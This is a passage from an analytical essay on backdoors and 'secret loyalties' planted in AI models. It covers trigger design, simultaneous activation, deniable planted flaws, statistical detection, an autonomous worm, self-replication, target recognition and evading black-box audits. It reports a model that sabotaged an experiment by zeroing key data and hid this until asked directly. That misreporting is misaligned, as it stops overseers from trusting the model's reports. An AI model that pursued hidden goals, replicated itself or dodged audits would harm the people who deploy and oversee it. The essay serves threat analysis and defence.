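Anyone who uses a scanner to recover a working trigger can set off the behavior wherever they can get text into a prompt, perhaps long after the author planted it. If the author's own government or business partners run the model, an outsider can use the behavior against them too.

A backdoor that responds to inexact triggers is easier for others to activate. In a 270-million-parameter model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Publishing a trigger lets deployers block it, but a filter for the exact string would miss many variants, and attackers can read the announcement too.

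### When many copies act at once

A date or a widely reported event can set off a hidden behavior in many places without a message from the author. Matsuoka warns that shared exposure invalidates the usual assumption that failures are independent. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have one outage within 100 days, and specialists can repair 50 a day. If the outages are spread out, about ten occur each day and the specialists fix them promptly. If they all happen on the same day, the last organization waits 20 days.

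An event is a less exact trigger than a date. An agent that reads the news might act within minutes, while one that sorts invoices might never learn of the event. A behavior triggered by the outbreak of a war could also start early if the model reads a novel about a war or a report of a military exercise. The author cannot send anything like the reply that shut down SUNBURST, so a behavior set for a particular date will start even if the dispute behind it has ended.

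A hidden behavior that acts everywhere at once suits disruption much better than espionage, because a spy usually wants quiet access to a few victims for a long time. Thousands of victims who replay their logs will soon find that they all run the same model, so the author should expect to use the behavior only once.

Whether one use is enough depends on what exposure would cost. Let $p$ be the chance that the behavior still works, $G$ the author's gain if it does, and $C$ the cost of exposure, which the author pays either way. The attack is worthwhile only if

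$$pG > C$$

If the author thinks $p$ is 20 percent, the gain has to be more than five times the loss $C$. A government about to start a war might accept this, since a few days of confusion could be very valuable and its relations with the victim are already ruined. For a company that sells AI models, $C$ includes the trust of every customer, so it would need an extraordinary reason to take the risk. An intelligence service might also refuse, because exposure could lead its targets to examine everything else from the same source.

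Even a government willing to accept the consequences of the attack would be reckless to make an invasion depend on it, because it couldn't confirm beforehand that the hidden behavior still worked at the places that mattered. The attack makes more sense as an addition to a plan that would work without it.

### Flaws that look like mistakes

Exposure harms the author less if nobody can prove the behavior was intentional. A planted coding flaw can look like one of the many that ordinary models produce, and even an investigator who traces it to the model may blame poor training.

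The best response is to compare the model's behavior with and without the suspected cue. The tester keeps the request otherwise identical, replaces the cue with a neutral equivalent such as another company's name, and repeats both versions many times. In the three Phi-4-mini models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained to write insecure code, about 88 percent of answers contained vulnerable code with the cue and 15 percent without it. Ten runs of each version would usually reveal such a gap.

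A careful author could choose a smaller effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 percent, about the size of the change that CrowdStrike reported for DeepSeek-R1, a tester would need roughly 400 runs with the cue and 400 without it. The tester also has to suspect the right cue. Testing 100 cues this way would take 40,000 runs plus the baseline. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, about five harmless cues would appear to matter by chance, so the tester would need to retest those.

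Political training may produce even a clear difference by accident, so the difference doesn't prove intent. If a clean original exists, comparing its weights with the suspect model's can show whether somebody altered the model after its release. In Tanveer's version of Phi-2, the altered weights stood out sharply, although harmless fine-tuning produced anomalies too. If the original developer planted the behavior, a clean version may not exist for comparison.

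Deniability also makes a flaw less useful to its author. A common coding mistake is easy to explain away, but any criminal who finds it can exploit it. To keep the benefit for themselves, the author has to put something specific in the payload, such as an encryption key only they know or the address of their own server. If several unrelated companies find the same 100-character key in their code, nobody will believe it was an ordinary error.

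## Whether a capable model can do the remote operator's work itself

The limits described so far mostly apply to a hidden behavior that follows a fixed rule, responding to a certain cue with a certain action. SUNBURST's operators could use judgment in dropping victims and changing tools. A capable model can also use judgment, so if someone could plant a goal in it instead of a rule, the model might choose victims and methods itself, and that person would have less need to send orders.

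### A fixed rule and a planted goal

Some researchers call such a goal a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The principal could be a government, a company executive or another powerful actor, and need not be the person who planted the loyalty.

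*A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarizes that paper, describes loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth ranges from responding to a single password to constantly watching for an opportunity. Action breadth ranges from producing one fixed output to doing whatever the model thinks would serve the principal best. A rule that produces a faulty login page for a named bank is narrow on both scales, while a model that aims to help that bank's main rival would be broad on both. Such a model might write the faulty page for the bank's programmers, give the bank's finance staff bad advice about a merger, and behave perfectly for a security tester.

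To do the remote operator's work itself, the model would have to work out where it is running and who is using it, and keep pursuing the goal in situations its training never covered. It would also need suitable tools and enough time or memory to use them, and it would have to avoid detection.

### Malware directed by a local model

Experiments with malicious software show that a model can explore a machine and use tools without a remote operator. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes a prototype by the security company Dreadnode that needed no outside server. It used Phi-3-mini, a small language model running on the victim's machine, to find a badly configured service with administrator rights and create a harmless file as proof. The prototype worked only after its developer built special tools for the model and repeatedly refined the prompt.

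Clark notes that most computers have neither a built-in model nor a chip powerful enough to run one. Organizations that self-host a model, however, have already installed both. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) built a similar prototype in *Living Off the LLM*. They point out that an attacker who relies on the victim's model can't control which model that is or whether it will refuse. By contrast, someone who plants a hidden behavior chooses the model but not the software around it.

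In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines 15 times, for seven days each, without directing it. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

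The worm started with no knowledge of the network. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm looked up published descriptions of these flaws as it ran, and took control of the machines in 41 of 67 attempts. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had to study their target and write the attack beforehand.

Guan and colleagues deliberately set up a network in which every machine had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit and none had antivirus software or active defenses. Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, which implies roughly 30 failures in each run. On a monitored network, any of those failures could have alerted someone.

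The Dreadnode prototype and the worm both used ordinary models with no planted behavior, and the malicious goal came from the attacker's software and prompts. Guan and colleagues credit much of the worm's success to their harness, which divided the attack into stages, kept notes on each machine, stopped the model from repeating failed approaches and supplied technical guidance when needed. A hidden behavior would have to rely on the deployer's harness instead.

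An ordinary coding harness provides a shell and a file editor, but it may not provide lasting memory. A goal in the weights would be present at the start of every session, while the model would lose any record of earlier progress unless the harness saved it. The model could leave notes for itself in a file, but the deployer could read them.

Stronger models need less help from a remote operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into a vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, the later Opus 4.6 in 81 percent, and a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model in 33 percent. In October 2025, *Secretly loyal AIs* argued that planting a loyalty in Claude Opus 4 would gain an attacker nothing, because the model wasn't intelligent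 enough to use it. That argument is much weaker for newer models.

A compromised model that copied itself could reach organizations that never downloaded it, which no trigger can do. But copying requires a network connection and another machine powerful enough to run the model. At 16 bits per weight, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 54 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size is easy to notice. Guan and colleagues' worm didn't need a model on every machine, because weaker machines sent their queries to infected machines with graphics processors. Those queries also create network traffic.

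### Recognizing the intended victim

The worm tried to infect every machine it could reach, so it never had to work out whose network it was on. A model with a planted goal aimed at a particular victim would have to. Human operators can get this wrong too, as SUNBURST's apparently did when they confused a window manufacturer with Microsoft. A model working with that company's files would probably have noticed the mistake quickly.

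Judgment helps because a model can combine whatever clues it finds. If each clue is independent, the odds that it is at the target are

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times L_1\times L_2\times\cdots$$

where each $L$ is how many times more common a clue is at the target than elsewhere. With one target among 10,000 equally active organizations, a clue that is 500 times as common at the target still leaves the odds at only about 1 to 20. A second clue that is 100 times as common raises them to 5 to 1, or 83 percent.

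A fixed rule could also require both clues, but it would fail if the author had guessed either one wrong. A model with a planted goal largely avoids this problem because it could use an invoice at one company and an internal address at another.

The clues can still mislead a model, because a tester can build a convincing imitation of a bank's systems and an isolated model can't check it against the outside world. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that models can sometimes detect that someone is evaluating them, which would help a hidden goal survive testing. But a model that too readily treats its situation as a test would also do nothing at the real target, and whoever planted the goal would never find out why.

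### Holding a goal in unfamiliar situations

The least certain requirement is that a planted goal would keep working outside the situations used to train it. *AI Integrity* (2026) ranks sophisticated secret loyalties as harder to carry out than basic backdoors. One reason, according to *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, is that a loyalty has to guide the model's choices in many different settings, while a rule only has to link a cue to an action.

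A commenter on that post strongly disagrees, arguing that a model told in its prompt that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party already knows what the party is, roughly what it wants and how a loyal agent would behave. Training, in the commenter's view, would only have to switch that knowledge on. The commenter cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details so that it answered as Adolf Hitler only when the prompt asked for a certain format. The post's author replies that the difficulty is using training data to make a model pursue someone's interests, not giving it the knowledge, and that acting out a well-known person is much easier than planning on a principal's behalf.

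*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, provides some evidence on this question. They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit one politician. They used about 60,000 synthetic conversations, including many in which the model should refuse because the user showed no intent to commit such acts or favored someone else.

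The behavior appeared about 70 percent of the time in new conversations written by a different model, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without the right condition, and at most 1 percent of those about another politician. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger taught the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician after a fixed sentence. This worked every time with fewer than 900 training examples. Both the trigger and the payload differed, so the comparison doesn't show which made the loyalty harder to teach.

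The loyalty was also much weaker in less familiar conversations. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on poisoned conversations diluted with ordinary ones. These models showed the behavior in 56 to 65 percent of the new test conversations, but in only three of 300 conversations with an automated auditor. In most of those 300, the auditor lacked either the politician's name or the right condition, which partly explains the low rate. Still, they conclude that their training produced an especially narrow behavior, and think an attacker with better data could improve on it.

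A model can also pursue a hidden goal for the wrong beneficiary. When Lamerton and Roger left out the training examples in which the model should refuse, the model encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians in up to 19 percent of tests. These were mostly politicians similar to the intended one, so the model had apparently learned to favor a type of politician. Whoever planted the goal could add counterexamples if they discovered this before release.

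Even this experiment tested only part of the objection. Its researchers describe the model's actions as "pre-defined rather than freely chosen", so the model had some freedom in recognizing an opportunity but almost none in choosing how to act on it. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* describes an attempt to widen the same models' range of actions by training them with rewards for following written principles. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broad loyalties.

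Developers have a similar problem when they try to give a model good values. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If a leading developer with full control of training has this difficulty, someone planting a hidden goal probably does too. The difficulty doesn't protect against a fixed rule, which doesn't need to generalize far. Better training methods would also help both developers and people planting hidden goals.

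Imperfect reliability matters more for a long operation than for a single act. If a model had a 70 percent chance of acting on the goal in each of five independent decisions, it would act on it in all five only 17 percent of the time. Decisions within one session are probably linked, so the figure could be higher, but a plan that spans many sessions gives the model many chances to return to ordinary work.

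### Keeping the goal hidden

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into their models was hard to find because it was narrow. They tried five ways of drawing it out, such as asking directly or starting the model's answer for it. None worked on any of the trained models until the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then the highest success rate was 17 percent. Each test used only 30 answers. A second model could pick out some of the poisoned conversations in the training data, but someone who downloads only the weights usually can't inspect that data.

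A broader goal would give the model more chances to reveal itself. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a simulated AI laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged an experiment by replacing key data with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly. The case involved no planted loyalty, which suggests that a model can conceal its actions without special training, but a direct question may be enough to expose them.

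An author could train a model to deny having a hidden goal, but every copy would have to keep denying it. If 10,000 independent copies each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the goal in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent. SUNBURST's operators reduced this kind of risk by shutting down copies they didn't need.

A model that looks for opportunities has to consider them, even when it decides not to act. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that defenders could look for traces of this deliberation in the model's internal calculations. Written reasoning may become less useful, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey's team now puts more emphasis on monitoring internal calculations, but the secret loyalty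 post describes its own proposals for finding a hidden goal as still somewhat aspirational.

### What judgment can't replace

A future model that met all four requirements could do much of the operator's work, but an operator also knows things that a model on an isolated machine could not work out by reasoning.

Let $W$ stand for what the author wants after release, $s$ for everything the model can observe, and $a$ for its action. The weights are fixed, so $W$ can affect the action only through $s$. If the model would observe the same things whether or not the author still wanted the attack, then

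$$P(s\mid W=\text{attack})=P(s\mid W=\text{stop})\;\Rightarrow\;P(a\mid W=\text{attack})=P(a\mid W=\text{stop})$$

A more intelligent model can draw better conclusions from $s$, but it can't respond to a difference that $s$ doesn't contain. The table applies this to the six functions of a remote channel.

| Function | What a model's judgment could provide | What still requires communication |
|---|---|---|
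| Observing | An understanding of its own surroundings | Any report to the author |
| Selecting | A decision about whether this user is a target | A comparison of victims across separate machines |
| Tasking | An action suited to the victim | A new order |
| Correcting | Another attempt after a failure | A repair to a badly learned goal |
| Bringing data back | Recognition of valuable data and of an available route | The route itself |
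| Withdrawing | A decision to stop based on what it can see | A stop on the author's order |

A copy that selects targets without communicating can't detect whether another copy has already done the job or whether investigators have exposed the attack. Even the worm depended on communication, since its copies reserved targets and shared stolen passwords over the network.

If the deployment does provide a connection, a model with judgment might find a way to return data by a route the hidden behavior's author never anticipated, such as posting it on a public website, but the author would still have to know where to look for it.

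The author's wishes could change in ways the model can't see. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a loyal AI that infers what its principal wants, and notes that the principal could be a role, such as the president of the United States. An isolated model might not know that an election had put someone else in that role. It could keep serving the previous president's aims, or misjudge what the new one wanted.

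A planted goal is more dangerous than a fixed rule to its author if the author later changes sides. A rule that deletes one folder can do only that, whereas a model with a broad goal could keep finding new ways to pursue it. The author could train the model to stop when it reads news of a peace agreement, but the news might never reach an isolated machine. Defenders who learned of this condition could also stop the model with a false report.
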